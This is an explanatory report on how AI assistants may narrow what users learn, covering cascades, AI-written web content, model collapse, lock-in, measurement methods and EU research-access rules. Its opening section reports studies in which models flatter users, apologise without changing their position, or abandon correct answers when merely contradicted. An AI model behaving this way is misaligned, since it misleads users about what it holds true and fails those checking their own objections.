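A user who knows something the assistant left out can say so, but whether this helps depends on how the model responds. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put 210 questions to 14 models, challenged the answers with stock objections such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this," and collected 32,340 replies.

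| What happened to the original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| The model kept it | 65.0% |
| The model softened it | 18.4% |
| The model dropped it | 15.1% |
| The model replaced it with another | 1.5% |

The tone of the replies was a poor guide to whether the model had changed its position. The model validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by apologising or saying that they had a point, and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. It explicitly apologised in a third of the replies, but kept its original claim in 59% of those. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may therefore think the model has changed its position when it hasn't.

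The models were usually right to keep their claim, since about 96% of their first answers to factual questions were correct and a flat contradiction is no reason to abandon a correct answer. Some models abandoned correct answers anyway. Across all kinds of question, the share of replies that dropped the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. A model that gives way this easily can't help someone find out whether their objection is any good.

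The stock objections contained no new facts, so the study can't show how models treat a user who brings outside knowledge, such as a leaflet that contradicts the answer. A good assistant would keep its answer when told only "That's completely false" but change it when the leaflet was right. Only 12% of the replies supported the claim with a named source, so users seldom had anything to check.

When users challenged health advice, 57% of the replies deferred to an outside expert or source, often by recommending a doctor. The figure was 49% for legal advice but only 6% for factual questions. Someone who has asked about ibuprofen in pregnancy may gain more from being referred to a doctor than from winning the argument, because a doctor can ask how many weeks pregnant they are even if the conversation never mentioned it.

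## How does narrowing spread across users and models?

Narrowing can spread because people copy one another's conclusions, and because AI systems retrieve and learn from text that earlier AI systems wrote. Parts of this process are already visible in deployed systems. ChatGPT cites many AI-written pages, and people began posting less on a major programming forum after ChatGPT's release. The later stages, in which answers become narrower with every round, have appeared clearly only in simulations and small experiments.

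### Informational cascades

Long before AI assistants existed, economists showed how one early mistake can mislead a whole group of sensible people. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B.

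The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip, so she relies on the odds everyone knows and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone else. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the others a "herd externality".

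An informational cascade begins when people do best to follow the decisions of those before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out how often a group deciding this way goes wrong. Suppose people decide in turn whether a home remedy works, and the chances are even before anyone has evidence. Each person gets private evidence that is right 60% of the time, and sees what earlier people decided but not why.

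The first person follows their own evidence. The second person also follows their own evidence if it agrees with the first person's decision, and otherwise tosses a coin.

| First two decisions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 × ½ | 48% |
| Both wrong | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 × ½ | 28% |
| One right, one wrong | 0.6 × 0.4 × ½ + 0.4 × 0.6 × ½ | 24% |

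If the first two people agree, their decisions outweigh the third person's evidence, so the third person copies them and a cascade begins. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the process starts again with the next two people. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 37%.

Once a cascade has begun, adding more people doesn't improve accuracy, because their decisions no longer reveal their own evidence. The thousandth person is right 63% of the time, barely more often than someone who ignores everyone else. A majority vote among 100 people who each used only their own evidence would be right about 97% of the time.

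Cascades are also fragile. Because they rest on the evidence of very few people, a little new public information can end one. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that a mistake would eventually correct itself if people could see one another's evidence as well as their decisions. When someone passes on only an assistant's conclusion, others can't see the evidence behind it, just as they can't see why a diner chose restaurant A.

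### When everyone asks the same model

If everyone consults one assistant, they share its errors. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people on their own answer 60% correctly. Each person does much better by asking it. But if 100 people all adopt its answer, the majority is right 90% of the time, compared with 97% if they had judged separately. Judging separately would also typically leave about 40 people who disagree with the rest and can start an argument, but nobody disagrees when all 100 adopt the assistant's wrong answer.

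Agreement between people also becomes weaker evidence. If two friends who are each right 90% of the time reach the same answer independently, the chance that it is correct is about 99%, assuming the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. If both got their answer from the same assistant, the chance is still 90%.

Real assistants don't give everyone the same answer. As described earlier, an assistant can reach opposite conclusions on the same question five minutes apart, and people use competing products. But those products aren't fully independent, since models from five companies tended to make the same arguments about public questions. A shared source also has an advantage over a cascade, because a company can fix an error once for every later user.

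### AI-written pages in search results

AI-written text is now common on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that just under a quarter of the pages that automated readers can reach contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, and that the share's growth is speeding up. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

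Assistants retrieve and cite AI-written text. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions, most of which asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in a city. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) A detection program classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Detectors make mistakes, and comparison questions seem to attract more AI text; the June figure for the other questions was 27.5%.

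Druck and Smith then simulated what could happen if a model retrieved articles based on its own answers. Their most realistic version repeated three steps for up to 30 rounds:

1. The model answered a question ten times, using passages from real web pages that a commercial assistant had cited.
2. It expanded one of its answers into an online article.
3. The researchers added the article to the pool of pages, and a search tool chose the passages for the next round.

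In two other versions, the new articles replaced the original pages, either one at a time or all at once. Across all three versions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. For comparison questions, this meant that all ten answers named exactly the same things. The rate was about 75% in the version with the search tool. In one simulation about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at first and in none by the tenth round. When the researchers ran a question about Twitch streamers nine times, different names survived each time, so the outcome depended largely on chance.

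AI writing by itself did not seem to cause the collapse. In one set of simulations, about 40% of the original pages were AI-written, yet only about 3% of the questions had collapsed before the model's own articles were added. The model cited those articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. Its articles answered the questions more directly, but even among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, it cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3%.

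A collapse should be slower on the real web than in these simulations, where nobody else published anything and each new article faithfully repeated the model's answer to the exact question being asked. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they have not shown a collapse in commercial products. They also work for Graphite, a company that advises businesses on their visibility in AI search. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reports that companies already publish rankings that favour their own products in the hope that chatbots will cite them. These pages could make answers less trustworthy, but they add competing claims, whereas a collapse requires pages that repeat what the model already writes.

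AI-written text may come to dominate search results without much change in the accuracy of answers based on them. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and added AI-written articles one at a time. When AI-written articles made up two-thirds of the pool, they made up about 80% of the top ten results. The accuracy of the answers stayed between about 68% and 71% throughout.

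This is partly because the AI articles were better sources. Each combined several of the original pages, and 67% of them were correct, compared with 52% of the originals. Yu and colleagues call the result a severe loss of source diversity, but they measured the share of AI-written pages, not the range of claims. An article that combines several pages could contain more claims than any one of them.

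When the added articles were deliberately misleading, they took up about 19% of the top results in a simple keyword-based search system. A search system that used a language model excluded almost all of them, and the final answers rarely cited any. Search systems may therefore be better at filtering out bad AI text than at preserving a mix of human sources.

### AI text in training data

Some AI text on the web also ends up in the data that developers use to train new models. If a model learns only from another model's output, rare material tends to disappear. Druck and Smith compare this to rolling a die ten times and then reweighting it to match the results. A given number, such as 2, has a 16% chance of never coming up, and if it doesn't, the reweighted die can never roll it again.

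Training models on AI-generated text can degrade their output, which researchers call "model collapse". *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reproduces an example from experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained each generation of a small model on the previous generation's output. When asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

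Commercial developers train on filtered text rather than raw output from a single model. People choose which AI drafts to publish, and search engines, moderators and developers then screen them. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) therefore distinguishes random drift, as with the die, from selection, in which text survives only if it meets some standard. Selection could preserve unusual but useful text or remove it, depending on the standard.

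Several different models may decline more slowly than one when retrained on text that models wrote. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled everything the models had written, divided it up again and retrained each model on its share. They measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

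With one type of small model, a single copy had the best average score over the first three rounds, because it had all the original text to learn from. Over ten rounds, four copies did best, and with a version almost three times as large, 16 did best. Replacing 10% of the AI text with original text in every round helped the single model most, but several models still did better than one in the long run.

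The benefit may come both from models trained on different text supplying what the others lack and from each of the 16 models training on only a sixteenth of the deteriorating text. Hodel and West found that the smaller amount of text could not fully explain the result. Their test measured how well the models predicted text, not how many different claims they made, and even the larger version had only 350 million parameters. Rival companies also train on much of the same web, so their models may provide less variety than those in the experiment.

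This kind of decline has not yet visibly narrowed the claims that commercial chatbots make. Claims have become more varied across generations in nearly every model family that researchers have measured, though other improvements could be hiding some damage from AI text.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Models also learn from the people who use them. If those people got their opinions from an earlier version of the model, developers may mistake the model's influence for independent evidence of what people think. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population.

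In their mathematical model, one assistant and its users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes measurements and tells the assistant what they believe. The assistant combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users treat its report as new evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The population locks in to a wrong value if:

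(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the assistant's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated certainty in full. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the result is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the assistant's confidence grows fourfold each time it passes through the users and back, and old errors outweigh new measurements. With both weights at 0.05, the result is 0.25, and the returning confidence shrinks with each round trip.

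A very popular assistant would not necessarily cause lock-in, even though the number of users appears in the formula. Qiu and colleagues caution that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent evidence work against the loop. Their theorem also counts any permanent error as lock-in, however small. If an assistant learned from only one person, lock-in would require λ₁ × λ₂ to exceed 1, so at least one of them would have to trust the other's belief more than its stated certainty justified.

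The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that discussed political and social questions. Each agent stated a belief, consulted an "authority" that had read all the agents' beliefs, and revised its own. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over time, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually,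 all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

Something else may have changed around the time of the updates, and the topics people raise with a chatbot are an imperfect measure of their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage, and it does not show that anyone became locked in to a false belief.

The loop could also split people into camps. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), a piece of speculative fiction, describes political groups that each rely on their own assistant, with the assistants getting ever better at keeping their users. Views within each camp would narrow, but the camps would still disagree with each other.

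### When people stop contributing

People who get an answer in private have less reason to ask in public, where others could read the replies and later models could learn from them. *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found a 16% drop in activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. The drop is real-world evidence that people contribute less, but it does not show that later models became worse or narrower. Many of the missing posts may have been questions the site had already answered.

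*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of the long-term risk. When people work something out for themselves, they solve their own problem and also add a little to what everyone knows. AI advice can replace this effort without replacing what it adds to shared knowledge. According to a summary from MIT, moderately accurate AI can leave people in the model better off, while very accurate AI can leave them worse off because they stop learning. If shared knowledge in the model falls below a certain level, people have even less reason to learn, and shared knowledge keeps falling.

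*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that this risk is real but objects that the outcome depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also questions their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. They themselves mention AI's contribution to designing new proteins.

In Peterson's model of knowledge collapse, people can resist the narrowing. In each round, each of 25 people can pay for a sample from the full range of knowledge, pay less for an AI sample from roughly the middle half of that range, or buy nothing. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so neglected ideas become more valuable. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the current public knowledge to be the full range.

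Peterson measured how far public knowledge ended up from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half the price. A 20% discount more than doubled the distance, even though people could seek out rare knowledge and were paid for finding it.

The result depends on several assumptions:

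- AI samples never contain rare knowledge. If they leave out only the most extreme cases, the effect is minimal.
- People adjust slowly to what they earn. If they notice sooner that rare knowledge pays better, they prevent much of the damage.
- New generations mistake what they inherit for everything there is. Without this assumption, rare knowledge becomes scarcer but the loss does not grow over time.

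Peterson calls the shape of "truth" in the model a metaphor, so the distances are not forecasts. The assumption about AI samples is too strict for current chatbots, which can name far more people, proofs and arguments when asked than they do by default, so the model fits someone who accepts the first answer better than someone who keeps asking.

Another simulation suggests that people can escape the problem if they notice when copying has failed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying helps individuals but leaves the population no better off, because copiers depend on others to learn for them. The paradox remained when the simulation included an AI system, but it went away when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a bad result. As with the washing machine's wrong cycle times,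 though, people must be able to see that the result was bad.

### Better individuals, more similar groups

When people use the same assistant, their work can improve but also become more alike. Axios describes a study by the Wharton researchers Nave, Terwiesch and Meincke in which people who used ChatGPT produced stronger ideas, but those ideas tended to be similar. Ghafouri cites similar findings from academic writing, professional communication and visual art.

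In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to a chatbot made people more accurate and also brought those with opposite leanings closer together. This convergence helps when people are working out a tax bill, but it is harder to call an improvement when they are deciding how much money to give a stranger, because that question has no correct answer.

AI assistants do not always make a group more alike. In the *Washington Post* experiment, readers with AI answers covered a slightly wider range of topics as a group than readers without them. Those readers chose what to look up in a large archive, whereas the Wharton participants asked ChatGPT for ideas. An assistant probably makes a group more alike when it gives everyone the same starting point, and less so when people bring different questions.

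Convergence can also be useful. People who share some facts can argue about what to do rather than about what happened, and the *Post*'s AI answers brought widely shared information to more readers. Ghafouri argues that when AI puts specialist knowledge into a standard form, people can combine ideas from different fields more easily. Variety might then fall within each field but rise overall. The argument is theoretical, and Ghafouri expects the benefit only if people question and rework what AI gives them.

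New human writing also keeps entering these systems. The detector classified 57% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as human-written, even though most of the questions were the kind for which AI-written pages are common. Retrieval can bring a new study or an eyewitness report into an answer within days, without a new model. But someone still has to publish it, so a fall in human contributions threatens future answers more than the amount of AI text alone does.

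## How should narrowing be measured?

The most useful measure of narrowing is how many important, accurate facts people miss when they use an assistant, compared with similar people who don't use one. The studies described so far counted citations, claims, topics, clicks or changes of opinion rather than measuring this directly. These counts can lead to different conclusions about the same answers, even when nobody has made a mistake.

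### Five things researchers can measure

| What researchers study | Usual measure | Data needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system writes | Range of claims or sources across many answers, for example by Hill-Shannon diversity | Repeated answers to set questions | Whether anyone asks those questions |
| What one user is shown | Claims, topics or sources on the screen | A copy of the page or conversation | Whether the user read it |
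| What the user opens | Clicks, pages visited, time spent | Browsing records | What the user learned from the answer itself |
| What the user comes to believe | Test scores or opinions before and after | Surveys, ideally with a comparison group | Effects on anything the survey left out |
| How alike many users become | Overlap between pairs of users, or variety across the whole group | The same measurement for many people | Whether they agree because the answer is right |

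Researchers go wrong when they measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. Citation audits, including measures such as coverage parity, describe answers, not their readers. Click counts miss what people learned from the answer itself, as in the *Washington Post* experiment.

Measuring what people believe comes closest to measuring what matters, but researchers can find only the gaps they think to ask about. If they base a quiz about heat pumps on the assistant's answer, people who read that answer will do well even if it never mentioned insulation. The questions should therefore come from an independent source. Researchers can also ask people to list everything they would check before buying a heat pump.

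### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Suppose an answer about heat pumps contains 12 relevant claims. The first page of search results links to ten pages that together contain 30, but a typical person opens only one, which contains 8. A good library contains 60. The answer is then 60% narrower than the ten pages, 50% broader than the page the person would have opened, and 80% narrower than the library. Compared with not looking anything up, it adds 12 claims.

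The ten links show what people could easily have read, but people open few of them. The pages they open are a better baseline for the effect on ordinary users. Researchers can't observe which pages an assistant's users would have opened without it, so they need a comparison group.

Any answer is narrow compared with a library, so that comparison can't show that an assistant made anyone worse off. It can still show what an answer leaves out, and Kirsten and colleagues used Wikipedia's lists of physicists and composers for this purpose. "No search at all" is the right baseline for questions that people would never have typed into a search engine. Conlon and Schwardmann used such a baseline when they compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who decided immediately.

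These baselines all change over time. A page of search results in 2026 contains AI-written articles that did not exist in 2022, so comparing an assistant with search increasingly means comparing two AI-influenced sources of information.

### Variety of what?

Sites are the easiest to count, but ten sites can carry the same press release. Counting topics shows whether someone read about both immigration and gun violence, but not whether the articles disagreed. Counting claims is more precise, but it doesn't distinguish two compatible facts from two opposing arguments. To count viewpoints, researchers must decide beforehand which positions exist, and they may overlook the one missing from what the person read.

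Balance between viewpoints does not guarantee a wide range of facts. Kirsten and colleagues illustrate this with three groups that each hold different knowledge. Suppose midwives, pharmacists and patients each know three different useful facts about a medicine. An answer that includes one fact from each group represents them equally but leaves out six of the nine facts.

The best unit to count depends on what people are worried about. Claims suit a question about a medicine, and arguments suit a question about a ballot measure. Sites are the right unit for finding out whether small publishers are losing readers.

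Some questions should not produce varied answers. Kirsten and colleagues sort questions by whether they are open to interpretation and whether they have a finite number of valid answers. "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" is precise and has a fixed set of answers, so researchers can check a response against a list. "Why do people lie?" leaves open whether the person wants a psychological, social or philosophical explanation. Nobody could list every valid answer, so researchers have to group the answers into types. Without sorting questions this way, an audit might treat ten identical, correct answers to a factual question as evidence of narrowing.

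### Which claims should count?

A count that treats every claim equally rewards an assistant for making things up or adding trivia. Kirsten and colleagues avoid the first problem by defining coverage as the share of *valid* answers that a system gives. If A is the set of valid answers and A′ is what the system produced, then:

coverage = |A ∩ A′| / |A|

The numerator counts only answers in both sets, so an invented physicist does not increase coverage. Under this measure, coverage is narrow when the number of valid answers falls below a threshold, which should depend on the question and the user's needs.

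This formula still gives a warning and a piece of trivia the same value. A simple remedy is to give each valid claim a weight for importance and divide the total weight of the claims a person received by the total weight of all the claims on the list. Suppose the list for ibuprofen in pregnancy has four claims:

- the stage at which the advice changes (weight 5)
- the usual alternative (weight 3)
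- the year the drug first went on sale (weight 1)
- the inventor's name (weight 1)

One answer makes five claims, two of them false. The true claims give the alternative, the year and the inventor, for a weighted coverage of 5/10, or 50%. Another answer makes only two claims, giving the stage and the alternative, but has a weighted coverage of 80%. Researchers should report false claims separately rather than subtract them from the score, because a person can learn everything important and still be misled about something else.

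The weakest part of this method is that someone has to choose the weights. The earlier test of whether a missing claim would have mattered to a careful reader can guide that choice. Several specialists should rate the claims independently before seeing any of the assistant's answers, and the researchers should check whether the result holds with different weights. Where specialists disagree about whether a claim is true, the list can include the fact that they disagree.

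Language models can do some of the checking, but Kirsten and colleagues note that the models are unreliable judges of quality in expert fields. In their study, they used models only for simple tasks, such as extracting a name from a text. They also warn that reference lists are incomplete and may have their own biases, as Wikipedia's lists do.

### One set of data, opposite results

In this invented example, four people want to know whether to buy a heat pump. With ordinary search, each person opens two pages and learns about one consideration from each page. With an assistant, they open no pages and all get the same answer.

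| Person | What search showed them | What the assistant showed them |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Price, noise | Price, running costs, grants, noise |
| Ben | Price, insulation | Price, running costs, grants, noise |
| Chloe | Grants, radiator size | Price, running costs, grants, noise |
| Dev | Grants, planning rules | Price, running costs, grants, noise |

| Measure | Search | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
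| Considerations per person | 2 | 4 |
| Different considerations across the group | 6 | 4 |
| Average overlap between two people | 11% | 100% |
| Pages opened per person | 2 | 0 |
| People who learned about insulation or radiator size | 2 | 0 |

The overlap between two people is the number of considerations both saw, divided by the number at least one of them saw. With search, Ana and Ben share one of three considerations, as do Chloe and Dev, and the other four pairs share none.

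As in the ibuprofen example, the assistant broadened what each person saw but narrowed what the group saw as a whole. If insulation and radiator size determine whether a heat pump can heat these homes, the last row matters most. With search, Ben could have warned the other three about insulation, but with the assistant nobody would have known to mention it.

Now suppose the company adds insulation to the assistant's answer. The group's range is still smaller than with search and the overlap is still 100%, but all four people now know something that only Ben knew before. People can therefore become both much more alike and better informed, so overlap alone is not evidence of harm.

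Overlap and breadth can also rise together in real data, since people who each see more are more likely to have something in common. In the *Washington Post* experiment, Lee and colleagues found that AI answers broadened readers' topics, and that pairs of readers with the answers had more similar topics than pairs without them.

Someone who sees more material usually sees more topics, whatever the source. Lee and colleagues therefore equalized the amount of material per reader and repeated their analysis. Readers with AI answers still spread their attention more evenly across topics, so the amount of material alone did not explain the result.

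### Comparing research designs

Scripted test accounts are the cheapest way to study what a system writes. A program puts the same questions to an assistant many times, from accounts that differ in only one respect, such as language or stored memories. This lets researchers separate the effect of that difference from random variation. But the questions may be tidier than real ones, and no real user reads the answers. The accounts should use the ordinary website or app, because answers from a company's programming interface may differ.

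Donated chat histories contain people's real questions and follow-ups, sometimes over months or years, so they are the best record of how an assistant's omission affects what someone asks next. However, the people who agree to donate may be unusual, and they may delete embarrassing conversations first. The histories also don't show what people did after closing the assistant, or what they would have read without it.

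Browsing panels follow people across many websites, so they are better for studying what people open. But He, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *SearchLog* that traditional records of queries, clicks and visited pages miss AI summaries that people read without clicking. They built a browser extension that saves a copy of each results page, including any AI summary from Google or Bing, and records scrolling and the text under the mouse pointer. These records are better evidence that someone read an answer, though people can also read without moving the mouse.

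SearchLog is meant for laboratory sessions rather than continuous monitoring, partly because copies of pages and typed text can be very private. It does not yet record conversations with separate assistants such as ChatGPT. He and colleagues tested it on demonstration tasks without real participants, and they warn that it needs updating whenever a search engine changes its layout. The extension in the AI Mode experiment had the same problem.

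Randomly removing the AI answer gives the best evidence about cause and effect, because the people who see it and the people who don't should otherwise be alike. But the *Post* assigned readers by browser cookie, so someone who used both a phone and a laptop could have been in both groups, which would understate the difference between them. Removing answers for a few thousand people also can't show what happens when publishers lose income or when a whole population reads the same summaries.

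An experiment that removes the whole answer doesn't show which part of it mattered. Lee and colleagues suggest keeping the question and the source articles fixed while separately varying the answer's text and the position of its citations. Researchers could then test, for example, whether a sentence about disagreement between sources leads people to read further.

### What EU law lets researchers request

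AI companies can record what each user was shown and test new features on random groups, so they may hold better data than outsiders can collect. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, lets researchers request some of it. The Act places extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Google's search engine was already one of these services, and the European Commission added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. According to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

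The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of data access for researchers. Those who have no commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data may use whatever is publicly accessible on a service. To get non-public data, they must also belong to a research institution, promise to publish their results free of charge and apply to a national regulator, which normally has 80 working days to decide. In both cases, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections, public health and freedom of information.

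Non-public data would be more valuable than public data for studying narrowing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) lists examples of what researchers can request, including the content each user was exposed to, their history of engagement and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different users. If a company had tested an AI answer this way and assigned users at random, researchers could analyse the test as a ready-made experiment. They would still need surveys to find out what people believed.

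Few researchers have benefited so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, most of them about social media. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, Bruns (2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS said in a September keynote that regulators had not approved any applications. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that failed five of seven criteria and was rejected by the Irish regulator after about 80 working days for that reason.

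One pending request is directly about AI answers. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay with the Overview, as it explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is already using its access, but Weller's account less than two weeks later suggests the group was still waiting.

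It is also unclear how far the law covers chatbots. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users. Many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does not, researchers may find it harder to get data on sycophancy or stored memories, which affect conversations with or without a search. Assistants with too few users for designation are outside these access rules. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reports that on 4 December 2026 the Commission began an evaluation of the DSA, which will examine which services the law covers.

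Researchers can also collect public data themselves. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to *Digital Services Act* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the Commission believes eligible researchers may collect public data automatically without a platform's permission. This helps studies of public posts, but it is less clear how it applies to chatbots, whose answers do not exist until someone asks for them.

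Even when a request succeeds, the company prepares the data. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* quotes a Commission representative on the need to check such data against other sources. Histories donated by users could provide that check. If a company's records list seven sources for an answer, the user's own copy should list the same seven.

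### Habits and model updates

A two-week experiment can show that people click less, but it is too short to show whether they gradually stop looking for other sources. To detect that change, researchers need to follow the same people for months and measure how often they consult other sources, how varied their questions are and how well they do without the assistant.

The assistant will probably change during a study that lasts months. If people's questions become narrower after an update, people may have formed a habit or may be reacting to different answers. Researchers can separate these explanations better if scripted accounts ask a fixed set of questions throughout the study. A comparison group that starts using the assistant later would also help by showing how changes in the news or the seasons affect people's questions.

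Every result about a commercial assistant applies to a particular version on particular dates. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily got AI Overviews about the German government, including several that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor after he had left office. By late October, such Overviews had become less common. AlgorithmWatch did not know whether Google had changed the product in response to its complaint or for another reason. Someone who repeated the September test in October might have wrongly concluded that the first result was a mistake.

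Most people use AI products that companies update without asking them, so studies should report the product, model, dates and settings, and keep the original answers. Cited pages can differ greatly between two runs on the same day, so researchers also need to know how much answers normally vary before they attribute a difference between March and April to an update. Downloadable models are easier to study because researchers can keep an old version, but fewer people use them.

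### A protocol for testing containment

A test of containment has to measure both the narrowing and people's chances of noticing and escaping it. The plan below combines methods researchers have already used separately.

1. **Choose the questions and the baseline.** Take about 50 questions that people really ask about health, money and public affairs. Randomly assign participants to use the assistant, to use a search engine with its AI answers hidden, or to look nothing up.
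2. **List the important claims.** For each question, have several specialists independently list and weight the valid claims that could change a decision. They should finish before anyone collects an answer.
3. **Let people ask in their own way.** Recruit participants who differ in education, language and prior opinion. Describe a situation to them, such as a boiler that needs replacing, and let them write their own questions. Save everything they are shown.
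4. **Repeat the questions.** Put each participant's questions to the assistant ten more times from test accounts, with and without that person's stored memories. This shows whether an omission was bad luck, a response to the user or something that happens to nearly everyone.
5. **Count what people missed.** Calculate the weighted share of claims that each person never met and list the claims that nobody in the group met. Afterwards, ask people what they would do and why, since meeting a claim is not the same as remembering it.
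6. **Test whether people notice.** In an additional assistant group, remove one important claim from half of the answers, chosen at random. Ask all the readers how complete their answer was and what it might lack.
7. **Test whether people can recover the claim.** First give everyone free time with the assistant and the web, and record who looks further without a prompt. Then tell them that something important may be missing and offer a small reward for finding it.

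Researchers testing whether people notice a missing claim need to remove it at random, because a difficult question alone may lead people to rate an answer as incomplete. If readers of the shortened answers give the same ratings as readers of the full ones, they have not noticed the gap. Researchers should avoid urgent medical decisions in this test, and must tell participants about the missing claim before they leave.

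The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If half of the search group misses a claim, about 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% in the assistant group. Detecting smaller effects requires many more people. The researchers should publish their main measure and their threshold for a meaningful loss before the study, so that they can't later pick whichever measure gives the most striking result.

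The assistant contains its users, in the sense used here, if they miss more of the important claims than the search group does, rate incomplete answers as highly as complete ones, and seldom find the missing claims without a prompt. If they miss more at first but notice the gaps and find the missing claims on their own, the assistant narrows their information without containing them. If they miss fewer claims than the search group, the assistant has broadened what they find out, even if they opened no pages and all read the same answer.

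The recovery test also helps locate the cause. If participants get the missing claim as soon as they ask the assistant what else matters, the assistant could have supplied it, and the problem is its default answer. If they find it only on the web, the model may not have learned it, its searches may have missed it, or a filter may have removed it. If they can't find it anywhere, the search group probably missed it too, and the assistant is not the main obstacle.

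## What can make the range of information wider again?

An assistant can give people a wider range of information by volunteering important points they did not ask about, and people seem to accept this as long as the assistant does not argue with them. Companies can also give users more control over how an assistant selects information, and regulators can make companies examine what their products leave out. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on users, and some of them could narrow answers further.

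### Changing the answer

Chatbots can usually name more facts and arguments than they give by default, and they give more of them when a prompt asks for variety. A designer can put the same request in the chatbot's hidden instructions, which also helps people who don't suspect that anything is missing. Leung and Urminsky did this with a chatbot that answered questions about ageing, and people found its broader answers just as useful as ordinary ones.

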